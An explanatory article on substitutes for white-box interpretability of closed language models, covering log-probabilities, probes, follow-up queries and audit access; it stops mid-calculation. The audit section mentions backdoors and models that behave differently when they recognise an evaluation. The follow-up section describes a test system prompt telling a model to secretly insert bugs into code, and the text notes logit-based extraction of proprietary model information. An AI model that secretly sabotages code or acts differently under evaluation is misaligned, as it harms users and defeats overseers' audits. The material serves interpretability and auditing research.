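# Black-box and gradient-free substitutes for white-box interpretability methods

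## What do closed models withhold, and what counts as a substitute?

Interpretability is the study of what neural networks learn and why they produce the outputs they do. Most of its methods are white-box, which means they need a model's activations (the numbers it computes internally), its gradients (the derivatives of its output) or its weights (the parameters set in training). Providers of closed language models such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini seldom expose any of these. Customers send text through a chat window or an application programming interface (API) and get text back. Researchers who study these models therefore use substitutes, which are methods that need less access to answer questions normally answered with white-box methods. Many substitutes are black-box, using only inputs and outputs. Others avoid only gradients, and run the model forward many times instead of computing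 derivatives.

### From a prompt to an answer

Take a prompt that consists of a three-sentence passage and a yes/no question:

> The museum opens at ten. It stays shut on Mondays. Today is Monday. Is the museum open today? Answer Yes or No.

A transformer, the architecture behind nearly all current language models, splits this text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and looks up a vector (a long list of numbers) for each one. A stack of layers then updates the vectors. Each layer has an attention module, which moves information between token positions, and a multi-layer perceptron (MLP), which transforms the vector at each position separately. Attention lets "shut" and "Monday" affect the last position in the prompt, where the model computes its answer.

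Neither module overwrites what it receives. Each adds its output to a running sum, the residual stream. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of interpretability for AI safety, write the sum out, leaving aside some rescaling steps. At one token position, after n layers, it is

hₙ = h₀ + a₁ + m₁ + a₂ + m₂ + … + aₙ + mₙ

where h₀ is the token's starting vector, and aₖ and mₖ are what the attention module and the MLP added at layer k. Any vector that the model computes along the way, at one layer and one position, is an activation. The additive form is a large part of what makes transformers tractable to study, because a researcher can ask what a single term contributed.

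From the final vector at the last position the model computes one raw score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. It turns the logits into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total. Writing z for a logit,

p(No) = exp(z(No)) / (sum of exp(z) over all tokens)

Suppose a model gives "No" a probability of 0.90 and "Yes" 0.045. The log-odds of "No" against "Yes" are log(0.90) − log(0.045), or about 3.0. Both probabilities have the same denominator, so this is also exactly the logit difference, z(No) − z(Yes). Anyone who has the two log-probabilities can therefore calculate this difference without seeing inside the model. The separate logits remain unknown, since adding 10 to every one of them would not change any of the probabilities.

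Researchers use white-box methods to try to explain that 3.0 or to change it. Attribution gives each part of the input, or each component of the model, a score for how much it contributed to the output. The gradient version takes the derivative of the log-odds with respect to the vector for a word such as "shut", which measures how fast the 3.0 would change if that vector shifted slightly. Activation patching is a more direct experiment. The researcher runs the model on a second prompt whose passage ends with "Today is Tuesday", copies one activation from that run into the Monday run, and records how far the log-odds move towards "Yes".

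A probe is a small classifier. A researcher could train one on layer 12 activations from a few thousand passages like this one, each labelled "open" or "shut", and it might then predict from those activations alone whether the museum is open. Success would show that the information can be decoded from the activations, but not that the model uses it in answering.

Steering involves changing activations as well as reading them. In the method Barez and colleagues describe, the researcher assembles contrasting pairs of inputs, which here could be passages about places that are open and places that are shut. The researcher records the residual stream at the last token of each input and averages the differences within pairs to get a steering vector. Adding this vector at the same layer while the model generates its answer might push the model towards "Yes" whatever the passage says about Mondays.

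A sparse autoencoder is a second network, trained to rewrite an activation h as a combination of a few active features from a large dictionary. In its standard form, training minimises

‖h − ĥ‖² + λ‖f‖₁

where ĥ is the reconstruction and f is the list of feature strengths. The first term penalises a poor reconstruction; the second, weighted by λ, pushes most of the strengths to zero. On the museum prompt one active feature might respond to closures and another to days of the week. Those descriptions come afterwards, when people or another language model look through the texts that activate each feature most.

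### What an interface can allow

Authors sort access into black, grey and white boxes, and they draw the lines in different places. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, count sampling probabilities and inner activations alike as grey-box. In *Statistical Methods in Generative AI* (2025) the example of grey-box access is an output that comes with its probability. It is less confusing to name the access primitives, the basic operations that an interface allows on a model. From weakest to strongest:

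1. Sampled text. The user gets "No". A hundred repetitions would give about ninety "No"s, and so a rough estimate of the probability.
2. Log-probabilities. The user gets log(0.90) directly, and the log-odds too if the interface also returns a value for "Yes".
3. Reading activations, which is enough for a probe or a sparse autoencoder.
4. Writing activations, which patching and steering require.
5. Gradients of the output with respect to an input or an activation.
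6. Weights. Whoever holds them, and has the hardware, can do all of the above, fine-tune the model and copy it.

The order is a rule of thumb, and companies do not sell access in this sequence. Casper and colleagues note that OpenAI let customers fine-tune GPT-3.5 through an API without giving them its parameters. They also propose "de facto white-box" access for auditors, who could run any process they liked on the model remotely but could not take a copy of the parameters.

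Closed models also withhold information not on the list. *How Open Must Language Models be to Enable Reliable Scientific Inference?* (Michaelov, Arnett et al., 2026) describes a versioning problem: providers change the model behind a product name, sometimes without notice. Results on one benchmark of prime numbers changed by up to 60% between two 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. The paper also describes a credit assignment problem: the output may depend on a hidden system prompt (instructions that the provider places before the user's text), filters, or a web search, as well as the network. If the museum question were refused, nobody outside the company could tell whether the network or a filter had refused it. Both problems are serious for substitutes, which typically compare outputs across many queries and attribute the differences to changes in the prompt. If something else also changed,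 the score will be wrong without any error message.

Closed models also withhold information that some tests need. Michaelov and colleagues give the example of a camper who has forgotten her pillow and fills an old sweater with something. Comparing log-probabilities shows whether the model finds "leaves", which is odd but possible, more likely than "water", which would not work. Asking the model which word is more sensible instead tests how well it answers questions about language, which favours larger and more heavily fine-tuned models. Some APIs return log-probabilities, but Michaelov and colleagues say they know of no current closed model that gives them for tokens the user chooses. They conclude that interpretability from behaviour is possible on a closed model "only in principle", if researchers mitigate all these problems, and that mechanistic interpretability is impossible.

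### The usual substitutes

Most researchers work without access to the internals, usually by changing the input and observing the output. *LEX-EC* (2026), a framework for auditing how closed models classify personality, cites the earlier methods LIME and SHAP, which estimate how much each input feature contributed to one prediction, and CheckList, which tests a model under targeted changes to its input. Such methods need no internals, but they need many queries, and *Sentence-Level Attribution for Black-Box Large Language Model Outputs via Energy-Based Surrogates* (2026) describes them as prohibitively demanding on generative tasks. Asking the model to explain itself takes a single query, but, as *LEX-EC* also points out, a fluent explanation may not reflect the computation that produced the answer.

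| White-box method | Primitive it needs | Usual substitute | Quantity the substitute measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient attribution | Gradients | Input ablation: deleting or masking part of the prompt | Change in the output when that part is missing |
| Gradient-guided search for prompts that cause failures | Gradients | Finite differences: changes of known size to the input, scored with forward passes | Average slope of the output over the step taken |
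| Activation patching | Reading and writing activations | Swapping words in the prompt | Total effect of those words, through every internal path at once |
| Probe | Reading activations | Asking the model, or classifying its text | Information present in the output |
| Steering vector | Reading and writing activations | An instruction or examples in the prompt | Change in behaviour under that prompt |
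| Sparse autoencoder, used to look for hidden rules or goals | Reading activations | Inferring a rule from many outputs | How well the rule predicts new outputs |
| Circuit analysis (tracing which components produce a behaviour) | Reading and writing activations, often gradients | Surrogate model: an open model studied in place of the closed one | The mechanism of the open model |

Only finite differences, with small enough steps, aim at the same quantity as the method they replace. Every other row changes the question somewhat.

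### Three standards for a substitute

Whether the change matters depends on what someone will use the answer for. Fidelity is how close a substitute's result is to the result it stands in for. Researchers measure it by three different standards, so a claim of fidelity means little until the researcher states which one they used.

The standard that looks strictest is obtaining the same number. Log-odds computed from an API's log-probabilities meet it exactly, as shown above. A looser standard is reaching the same practical decision. Suppose an editor wants to know which sentence of the museum passage to fact-check. Gradient attribution gives the sentence about Mondays a score of 0.8 and deletion gives it 2.9, in different units, but both rank it above the sentence about opening at ten. The editor checks the same sentence either way, so deletion leads to the same decision despite producing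 a different number. A substitute can also come close to the right number and still change the decision. If the true log-odds are 0.1 and the substitute's estimate is −0.1, the numerical error is tiny, but the predicted answer changes from "No" to "Yes".

The third standard is that the substitute supports the same claim about mechanism, which even an exact measurement does not guarantee. Suppose two models both give log-odds of 3.0 on the museum prompt. One combines the rule about Mondays with today's date, while the other answers "No" whenever the word "shut" appears. Changing the last sentence of the passage to "Today is Tuesday" would distinguish them, so behavioural tests can rule out some mechanisms. But these tests cannot distinguish models that agree on every prompt anyone tries, and Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical input–output behaviour may run radically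 different computations.

### Is black-box access enough for an audit?

The sharpest dispute over these standards concerns audits, in which an examiner checks an AI system against set criteria. Casper and colleagues argue that black-box access is not enough. Auditors cannot test every possible input, so they guess which ones matter and miss rare failures such as backdoors (hidden triggers for bad behaviour). They also cannot tell from queries alone whether a behaviour comes from the model or its filters. A system may pass a simple statistical test for discrimination while still using a biased process, and a developer who knows the test can patch the outputs it covers. When auditors do find a failure, they learn little about its cause, so the developer has few options beyond training on the failing examples.

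They describe many black-box attacks as "simply indirect or inefficient versions of white-box ones". Some estimate a gradient over many queries when white-box access would give it trivially, and others are built on an open model in the hope that they transfer to the target. Their criticism is mostly about efficiency and precision. They accept that substitutes can work, and that some black-box attacks are competitive against language models in particular, where prompts written by people are among the most effective.

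Their stronger claim is that queries can show that a fault exists, but without further assumptions, no finite number of them can show that it doesn't. Their example is sycophancy, a model's tendency to pander to its user. If no classifier could tell from the model's internal representations whether users had said they were conservative or liberal, that would be good evidence that the model does not tailor its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning is sound, but the result will be rare, because a model that has just processed the words "I am a conservative" will nearly always carry some trace of them. Detecting that trace doesn't show whether the answers depend on it, and if one classifier fails to detect it, another might still succeed.

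Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, argue that auditors need at least black-box access. The same training data, training procedure or architecture can yield many different models, so inspecting any of these cannot establish how the model on sale behaves, whereas queries test that model directly. A black-box test also applies to any architecture, still works after a redesign, covers situations that have not yet arisen, and observes the behaviour that users encounter. Their main case is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. The law concerns selection rates across groups, and given a suitable set of test applicants, it is not clear that an auditor needs anything stronger than queries. The black-box test measures those rates directly, so in this case it is not a substitute in the sense used above.

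That last point seems right, and Casper and colleagues have no real answer to it. The other points are weaker objections to their position. Weights also belong to the specific model on sale, and Cen and Alur themselves rank weight access as strictly stronger than black-box access. Their statement that audit results are guaranteed to be faithful to behaviour in practice is too strong, since they list manipulation of audits among the open problems, and a model may recognise an evaluation and behave differently in it. They accept that black-box access is not always sufficient, and they cite Casper and colleagues for the view that stronger access can give a developer more information about what to fix. The remaining disagreement between the two papers is largely about defaults and cost.

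Two years later, Barez and colleagues support the case for white-box access for four purposes: detecting intentions that the outputs hide, explaining the internal mechanism of a behaviour, showing that a capability is absent, and giving guarantees that must hold beyond the inputs tested. Their evidence is less favourable to white-box tools for practical control and prediction. Prompting often changes behaviour more effectively, although it doesn't change the model itself, and in one comparison investigating agents with tools that read activations did no better than agents with transcripts alone.

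The survey also gives reasons not to treat white-box results as the ground truth for judging substitutes. When the two disagree, either may be wrong. A sparse autoencoder is itself a stand-in for the model, and it may contain features or circuits that the original lacks. Even exhaustive reverse engineering has needed revision. One team explained how small networks compute operations in mathematical groups, a second argued that the explanation was incomplete and proposed another, and a third found both incomplete.

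## How much of a model's internal state do log-probabilities reveal?

Log-probabilities are the most detailed output that closed models offer. In the museum example, the log-odds of 3.0 exactly measure the last vector the model computes before it answers, but only along one direction. How much more a researcher can learn depends on how many log-probabilities the interface returns and on what else the researcher asks.

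### One exact projection

After the final layer, the model rescales the residual stream at the last position. Call the resulting vector z (above, the same letter stood for a single logit). The model also has an output vector uₜ for every token t in its vocabulary. The logit of t is the dot product z·uₜ: multiply the two vectors entry by entry and add up the results. Since log-odds equal the difference between two logits, for any two tokens t and s

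log P(t) − log P(s) = z·uₜ − z·uₛ = z·(uₜ − uₛ)

The log-odds are therefore the projection of z onto the vector uₜ − uₛ, multiplied by the length of that vector. This holds for essentially all modern language models, according to *Sequences of Logits Reveal the Low Rank Structure of Language Models* (Golowich, Liu and Shetty, 2025). A researcher who read z inside the model and computed its dot product with uₜ − uₛ would get the same number as a customer who subtracted the two tokens' log-probabilities.

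A model with three dimensions is enough to show what this number leaves out. Let the output vector of "No" be (1, 1, 0) and that of "Yes" be (0, 1, 1), so that the difference between them is (1, 0, −1). Add a third token, "Closed", with the output vector (1, 0, 0). Two internal states then give:

| | z | Logit of "No" | Logit of "Yes" | Logit of "Closed" | Log-odds, "No" against "Yes" |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
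| State A | (2, 2, −1) | 4 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| State B | (2, −2, −1) | 0 | −3 | 2 | 3 |

The states have opposite second entries, but the log-odds of "No" against "Yes" are 3 in both because the output vectors for "No" and "Yes" have the same second entry. The second entry does affect the log-odds of "No" against "Closed", which are 2 in state A and -2 in state B. The model's most likely answer in state B would be "Closed".

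Each further token can add one more projection. Four suitable tokens would give three log-odds, enough to solve for all three entries of z. In a model whose vectors have 4,096 entries, the same calculation takes 4,097 log-probabilities. It also requires the output vectors, which customers of a closed model do not have, so they learn the size of a projection but not its direction. They can still compare two prompts on one model, as deletion tests do, because the direction stays the same. Comparing log-odds across two models is harder because each model has its own direction.

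### What stays out of reach

Most interfaces that return log-probabilities return only the largest ones. *What do your logits know?* (Fedzechkina, Gualdoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the usual number as 20 and names Gemini and several OpenAI models as examples. Twenty log-probabilities give at most 19 independent log-odds. For every other token, the user learns only that its log-probability is no higher than the twentieth. If the model favors "No" so strongly that "Yes" drops off the list, the user cannot calculate the log-odds between them, and closed models do not let users request a specific token's log-probability. The list also changes from prompt to prompt, so a comparison available for one prompt may be unavailable for the next.

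Even a complete list of log-probabilities does not directly reveal the activations in earlier layers. The next-token probabilities depend only on z, so earlier computation affects them only through z. Suppose the activations at layer 12 contain both the rule about Mondays and the opening time, but z retains only the answer "No". Another run could have quite different activations at layer 12 and still produce the same z, and therefore the same log-probability for every token in the vocabulary.

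Having the model process more text partly gets around this limit. When it processes a follow-up question, the attention modules in each layer read vectors computed at the same depth for earlier positions. Information that never reached z at the first answer can therefore affect the second. But that information is mixed with whatever the model has computed since, and an outsider cannot tell which layer it came from.

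### From one token to whole sequences

Suppose an interface returned the logits of all 100,000 tokens in a vocabulary. The full list of logits is the product Uz, where the rows of the matrix U are the tokens' output vectors. If z has 4,096 entries, U has 4,096 columns, and every list of logits is a weighted sum of those columns. The lists therefore lie in a space of at most 4,096 dimensions, even though each has 100,000 entries. A matrix of these lists from any number of prompts would have a rank (the number of independent rows) of at most 4,096. Log-probabilities differ from logits by a constant for each prompt, which can add one dimension.

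In 2024 Carlini and colleagues, and separately Finlayson, Ren and Swayamdipta, used this limit to obtain proprietary information about models behind commercial interfaces.

The limit also means that full logits lose very little information about z. If the columns of U are linearly independent, a collection of full logit lists determines z up to an unknown linear change of coordinates. A linear probe's weights can compensate for this change, so in principle the probe can draw the same distinctions from full logits as from z itself. The logits do not reveal the model's own coordinates, however, which a researcher would need to attribute an effect to a particular entry or direction inside the network.

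The architecture forces the rank to be low for a single token. Golowich and colleagues asked whether the rank is also low for longer continuations, where the architecture doesn't guarantee it. They built a matrix with a row for each opening text, or history, and a column for each pairing of a possible continuation, or future, with a token that might follow it. Each entry is the token's centred logit after that history and future, meaning its log-probability minus the average log-probability over the vocabulary. In the museum example, the passage would be a history, "so we went to the" a future, and "park" the token. They used up to 10,000 histories and 10,000 futures, kept the 50 most likely tokens for each future, and ran open models with between one and seven billion parameters.

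These matrices were approximately low-rank. Their singular values, which measure the strength of the independent patterns in a matrix, fell roughly as i^(−α), where i is the position when they are ordered from largest to smallest. For OLMo-7b, an open model with seven billion parameters, α was 0.536, and in most other cases it was also slightly above one half. When α is above one half, a fixed rank can achieve a given relative error however large the matrix becomes, whereas below one half the rank needed for a small error grows in proportion to the matrix. For the smaller OLMo-1b before any training, α was about 0.374, so the low-rank structure comes from training and not from the architecture alone.

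A fixed rank need not be small, however. With α at 0.536, the theoretical bound on the error shrinks as r^(−0.036), where r is the rank, so doubling the rank lowers the bound by only about 2.5%. Golowich and colleagues found more persuasive evidence in predictions. They measured how far a low-rank approximation's next-token probabilities were from the model's own. This distance fell steadily as the rank rose from 5 to 500, and the curve hardly changed as they enlarged the matrix.

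They also expressed a new history as a weighted sum of other histories, and generated 15-token continuations of it by combining the model's logits on those other histories. These continuations were closer to the model's own predictions than those of an earlier training checkpoint were. When they chose the weights using only the logits for the first token, the first token was good but later ones were significantly worse. The logits over many futures therefore contain information about a history that the logits for its next token do not.

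A low-rank approximation assigns each history a vector, and histories with similar rows mostly had similar meanings, but these vectors do not reveal the model's activations. If the matrix is approximately ΦΨ, where the rows of Φ are the vectors for the histories, it is equally (ΦA)(A⁻¹Ψ) for any invertible matrix A. The individual entries of the vectors are therefore arbitrary, and none of them corresponds to a layer or a component. Golowich and colleagues also prove that a language model has exactly low rank if and only if a certain simple recurrent network can reproduce it. That network has no attention and updates its state with one matrix multiplication per token. A transformer with exactly low rank would therefore have the same outputs as a network that works quite differently, so the rank describes the model's behaviour but does not determine its mechanism. They leave for future work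 whether anyone can extract features and concepts from the vectors.

### How much do the top logits contain in practice?

Fedzechkina and colleagues measured how much information is lost between the internal state and the output in three open vision-language models with 7 to 11 billion parameters. They showed each model a picture and asked a question such as "Is there a gray rubber cube in the image? Reply in one word". Some pictures were computer-generated scenes with three to ten simple objects, and the others were photographs. They then trained linear probes to recover facts about the picture, most of which the question did not ask about.

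The probes took as input either the residual stream at the best-performing layer or the logits for the first word of the answer, covering "Yes" and "No" alone or a larger set of tokens. To imitate a commercial interface, a further version kept only the 20 largest logits for each query and replaced the rest with the smallest of those 20. The lower limit was the generated text, a one-word answer that carries a single bit and on which no probe was trained.

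The table gives balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies for each possible answer) for one of the models, Qwen3-VL-8B. The larger set has twice as many tokens as the model has layers, or about 70.

| Fact about the picture | Guessing | Best hidden layer | "Yes" and "No" logits | About 70 logits | Same tokens, only the top 20 visible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Type of noise added to the image | 0.33 | 1.00 | 0.37 | 0.98 | 0.81 |
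| Colour of the object in question | 0.12 | 0.85 | 0.14 | 0.85 | 0.45 |
| Size of that object | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Material of that object | 0.50 | 0.84 | 0.50 | 0.71 | 0.60 |
| Presence of a person in a photograph, when the question is about something else | 0.50 | 0.94 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.52 |

About 70 logits contain a good deal of information unrelated to the answer. Probes on them match probes on the hidden layer for colour and come fairly close for size. With only 20 logits visible, the realistic limit, scores fall sharply. The probe for the unmentioned person scores 0.52, barely above chance, compared with 0.94 on hidden states, so the 20 logits fail as a replacement for hidden states in this test. Fedzechkina and colleagues correctly emphasise that many scores remain above chance under this limit, which matters for privacy.

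The "Yes" and "No" logits alone predict noise less accurately than the paper's summary suggests. The summary says they predict it "with high accuracy" because noise often changes the model's answer from "Yes" to "No". But on the computer-generated scenes, using these logits reduced the error in predicting the noise level only from 1.00 to between 0.77 and 0.78 across the three models, compared with 0.01 using the hidden states.

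A probe can also reach some of the higher scores without any information from the picture. The question always names the object's shape and often its colour, so a probe can do well by recovering the question's words. Fedzechkina and colleagues found that properties mentioned in the question were easier to predict, but those it left out were still predictable above chance from a dozen or so variants of "Yes" and "No". In the test with people in photographs, the question doesn't mention the people directly, though a question about a surfboard may still hint that someone is standing on it.

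They also compare the final logits with the tuned lens, a white-box method that translates each layer's activations into a provisional prediction of the next token. Tracking "Yes" and "No" through all the layers gives about 70 numbers, as many as the larger set of final logits. For Qwen3-VL-8B, a linear probe on these trajectories scored 0.62 on colour, 0.69 on material and 0.75 on the unmentioned person. The final logits did as well or better on colour and material, and almost as well on the person. The output-based substitute therefore roughly matches the white-box tool here, but the tool is narrow, since it reduces each layer to two numbers, and the substitute needs more than three times as many logits as the commercial interfaces return.

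### Does a probe find facts that the output misses?

Pictures test what a model retains from its input. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, studied facts learned in training, and asked whether models encode more of them internally than they express. They needed a measure that would apply to both sides. For a given question, take every pair made up of one correct and one incorrect answer, and let S be any method of scoring answers. Then

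K = (number of pairs in which S scores the correct answer higher) / (number of pairs)

One example is the question of which company makes the Volvo B58. The Volvo B58 is a bus, but BMW also makes an engine called the B58. Of six candidate answers, "Volvo" and "Volvo Buses" are correct and four are wrong, which makes eight pairs of a correct and a wrong answer. Gemma 2 9B gives "BMW" a probability of 0.761 and "Volvo" 0.012. Ranking by probability puts the correct answer first in three pairs, so K, the fraction of pairs ranked correctly, is 0.375. A probe on the model's hidden state ranks all eight pairs correctly.

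The full study covered about 1,700 questions on four subjects: spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question Gekhman and colleagues sampled 1,000 answers from the model, added the correct one if it had not come up, and had another language model mark them. They compared the probe with three scores based on output probabilities:

- the probability of the whole answer;
- the same probability adjusted for the answer's length;
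- the probability that the model endorses the answer when asked whether it is correct.

The probe had a higher average K than all three output-based scores in each of the 12 combinations of three models and four subjects. On average, its K was 40% higher than that of the best output-based score. The gap was 57% for Gemma and 14% for Llama.

Asking the model to check an answer produced the best of the three output-based scores throughout, which is why Llama's gap was small. Its gap was considerably larger against the other two scores. How much internal information appears to be missing from a model's outputs therefore depends heavily on how the researcher questions it.

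For 7.2% of the questions, the model never produced a correct answer in 1,000 attempts and gave the reference answer a probability below 0.01, yet the probe ranked the correct answer above every wrong one. A user who saw only the generated text would conclude that the model did not encode the correct answer.

The difference looks smaller when the task is to choose an answer. The models were right 21.2% of the time when they picked the most likely token at each step. Choosing the most probable of the sampled answers raised this to 22.3%, and choosing the one the probe scored highest raised it to 23.7%. The large gap in ranking led to a gap of only 1.4 percentage points in accuracy, mainly because the probe can't select an answer that the model never generates. When the correct answer was always among the candidates, the probe reached 32.0%.

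### Could the probe be supplying the knowledge?

The comparison in *Inside-Out* is uneven because the probe had 2,000 labelled training examples and a choice of layers, while the three output-based scores had no training. One could object that the probe learned something from the labels that is wrongly attributed to the model.

The probe can't have learned the tested facts from its training data. Gekhman and colleagues removed the test questions from that data, and for marriages they also made sure that no subject of a training question was an answer in the test, or vice versa. A linear classifier couldn't learn who made the Volvo B58 from 2,000 other questions. It could learn what correct answers in this dataset tend to look like. It could also learn to detect likely answers, because the correct training examples were always the model's own first choices and the incorrect ones came from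 much more random sampling. But a probe that only detected likely answers should rank answers about as well as their probability does, and this one ranked them better.

So the facts come from the model, and training teaches the probe how to read them. But the outputs may contain the same facts in a form that also takes training to read. Under the paper's definition, a model has hidden knowledge only if an internal score beats every possible output-based score, and the experiment tested only three such scores. The gap, 57% or 14%, is best interpreted as the difference between a trained reading of the hidden state and an untrained reading of the output.

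The image experiments do not have this problem because Fedzechkina and colleagues used the same labels to train probes on both the hidden states and the logits. The probes on hidden states still performed much better than those on 20 visible logits.

### Follow-up questions as a substitute for a probe

Sam, Finzi and Kolter (2025), in *Predicting the Performance of Black-box Language Models with Follow-up Queries*, also trained both sides, and the output often won. Their method starts after the model has answered a question. They ask it about 50 further yes/no questions, such as "Are you able to explain your answer?", each one separately, and record the probability of "Yes" every time. If x is the original question, a the model's answer and qⱼ the j-th follow-up, the j-th feature is

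P(yes | x, a, qⱼ)

A linear classifier learns from labelled examples to predict whether the model's answer was right. Its inputs include the model's stated confidence before and after answering and, on multiple-choice tasks, the probabilities of the options. Separate classifiers, trained for comparison, use either the hidden state at the last token or the full next-token distribution.

The table gives their AUROC results for the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model. AUROC is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen correct answer above a randomly chosen incorrect one, so guessing would score 0.5. "One question" means the single follow-up "Do you think your answer is correct?".

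| Benchmark | Hidden state | Full next-token distribution | One question | All follow-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions (open-ended) | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.85 | 0.95 |
| SQuAD (open-ended) | 0.70 | 0.68 | 0.79 | 0.95 |
| BoolQ (yes/no questions) | 0.79 | 0.78 | 0.68 | 0.84 |
| CommonsenseQA | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.55 | 0.83 |
| WinoGrande (resolving ambiguous references) | 0.59 | 0.60 | 0.52 | 0.53 |
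| HaluEval (detecting false statements) | 0.61 | 0.62 | 0.50 | 0.68 |
| DHate (detecting hate speech) | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.66 | 0.86 |

Across three sizes of Llama, the follow-ups scored higher than the hidden state in all six open-ended comparisons, but the hidden state scored higher in nine of the 15 comparisons with a fixed set of answers. The hidden state and the full distribution scored almost equally on every benchmark except Natural Questions. This fits the argument above that full logits preserve nearly everything in the final vector.

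On Natural Questions, the probability from a single follow-up question did better than a classifier given the entire hidden state. The model computes that probability from its own activations, so anyone with white-box access could obtain it too, and the outputs cannot contain more information than the internals. The hidden-state classifier made poor use of the internals. It also transferred badly between datasets. When trained on SQuAD with the largest Llama model, it scored 0.49 on Natural Questions, no better than guessing, while the follow-up classifier scored 0.90.

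The advantage was also much smaller on closed models, where researchers need such a method. With GPT-3.5 and GPT-4o-mini, the follow-ups scored between 0.68 and 0.71 on the two open-ended benchmarks, and another black-box method did slightly better in three of the four comparisons. But the follow-ups came first on mathematics and programming problems, with scores between 0.68 and 0.79.

Follow-up answers can also reveal a hidden instruction. Sam and colleagues gave GPT-4o-mini a system prompt telling it to secretly insert bugs into any code it wrote and otherwise behave normally. The classifier that used follow-up answers distinguished this version from the ordinary one in every test case, and one that used only the top log-probabilities was right 88% of the time. Both classifiers were trained on labelled examples of the tampering, which an auditor looking for an unknown instruction would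 not have.

These results don't show what the follow-up answers measure. Many of the questions, such as "Can you create images?" and "Do you use encryption to secure data?", have nothing to do with uncertainty, so the answers may not be reports of the model's own uncertainty. Sam and colleagues also replaced the questions with unrelated sentences, including one about rain pattering on a window. The probability of "Yes" after these sentences still helped predict whether the original answer was right, although the real questions generally worked better.

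The prediction is useful for deciding which answers to check by hand, whatever produces it. But a "Yes" to "Are you sure?" can't be treated as a reading of an internal confidence variable. Sam and colleagues don't claim that it can, and they describe the features as abstract inputs to a predictor, not as explanations. The probabilities may depend on some internal signal of error, or only on how hard the question looks and how the answer is worded. Testing a classifier given only the text of the question and answer would help separate these possibilities. If it predicted success equally well, there would be no need to suppose that the follow-ups detect anything about the model's internal state.

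## What can replace log-probabilities when they are withheld?

OpenAI does not return log-probabilities for its strongest models, and Anthropic does not return them for any Claude model. Researchers who study these models can instead ask the same question many times and count the answers, or ask the model to judge an answer or say how confident it is in that answer.

### Which closed models still return them

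*Surrogate Fidelity* (Chlenski, Carmichael and colleagues, 2026), a study of whether open models can explain closed ones, left out the Claude and GPT-5 families because neither exposed any log-probabilities. This is still true of Claude. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility*, which documents an interface for software written for OpenAI's models, lists the log-probability settings as ignored and the matching response field as always empty.

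The statement was too broad for GPT-5. In *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, users got log-probabilities from GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3-codex and GPT-5.4. At least some of these users had switched off reasoning, the text a model generates for itself before it answers. GPT-5.1 returned up to five alternatives, while the other three models produced a server error when a user asked for more than one. A later request to GPT-5.4 for 20 alternatives succeeded, but the same request to GPT-5.4-mini failed.

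According to OpenAI's developer guide *Using GPT-6*, as it stood in November 2026, developers can request log-probabilities only with reasoning off. This is possible with GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna, but not with GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol, the two models at the top of OpenAI's range, because their reasoning cannot be turned off.

| Models | Log-probabilities | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
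| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol | None | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-6.1 Terra, GPT-6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna | Only with reasoning off | OpenAI's guide |
| GPT-5.1 to GPT-5.4 | With reasoning off, for one to 20 tokens | Forum users' tests |
| GPT-4o, GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | The most likely tokens | Chlenski and colleagues |
| Claude | None | Anthropic; Chlenski and colleagues |

Google's support for log-probabilities also depends on the interface. LangChain, a software library for building on language models, documents a Gemini setting that returns between one and 20 candidates for each token. But in *OpenAI API compatibility and logprobs*, a thread on Google's developer forum, Jiri_Podivin reported an error when requesting log-probabilities through Gemini's OpenAI-compatible interface, and a reply confirmed that this interface did not support them.

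Switching reasoning off also changes what the researcher is measuring. According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-5.4*, reasoning was off by default in GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.4, so their log-probabilities came from the mode most software would use. OpenAI made medium reasoning the default for GPT-5.6 and GPT-6.1 Terra, so their log-probabilities come from a mode that customers get only if they turn reasoning off.

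### Faults in the numbers that do come back

Providers do not explain how they calculate the log-probabilities they return, and Michaelov and colleagues object that the calculation is neither transparent nor deterministic. One user in the forum thread *Logprobs deprecated for gpt-5 models?* claims that OpenAI calculates log-probabilities separately, hiding special tokens (markers that structure a conversation) and masking any sampled token outside the 20 most likely. OpenAI has not confirmed this, though *Class ChatCompletionTokenLogprob.TopLogprob*, in its Java library documentation, specifies a log-probability only for tokens within the top 20.

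Some such adjustments would be harmless. If a provider removes a few tokens and rescales the rest, every remaining log-probability rises by the same amount, so the log-odds between any two remaining tokens stay the same. A change of temperature would matter more, because temperature is a setting that divides every logit by a constant before the model turns them into probabilities. At a temperature of 2, the museum example's log-odds of 3.0 would become 1.5.

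Identical queries can also return different values. Hardware, software versions and the numerical precision of the weights all affect a model's output, and providers rarely disclose them. Michaelov and colleagues add that generation is not fully deterministic even when an interface lets users control how the model picks tokens. A researcher can measure this variation by sending the unchanged prompt several times. If the log-odds range from 2.9 to 3.1 across those runs, a change of 0.1 after deleting a sentence is not evidence that the deletion had an effect.

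Some APIs omit log-probabilities without returning an error. Anthropic's compatibility interface accepts a request for them but ignores it. When forum users tested GPT-5 models with one of the two relevant settings alone, the request appeared to succeed but the response contained no log-probabilities. In another thread, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user found that GPT-5.1 returned an empty list whenever the request also fixed the format of the answer, while GPT-4.1 returned the values. Software that fills such gaps with zeros will record each missing probability as 1, because the logarithm of 1 is zero.

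### Counting answers

The simplest substitute is to send the same prompt n times and use the share of replies that give an answer as an estimate of its probability p. The standard error, which is the typical size of the chance error in that estimate, is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

Suppose that "No" has a probability of 0.9 and that "Yes" takes the whole of the remaining 0.1. With 100 samples the standard error is √(0.09/100) = 0.03. The log-odds are log(0.9/0.1), or 2.2, and their standard error is approximately

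1/√(np(1 − p)) = 1/√9 ≈ 0.33

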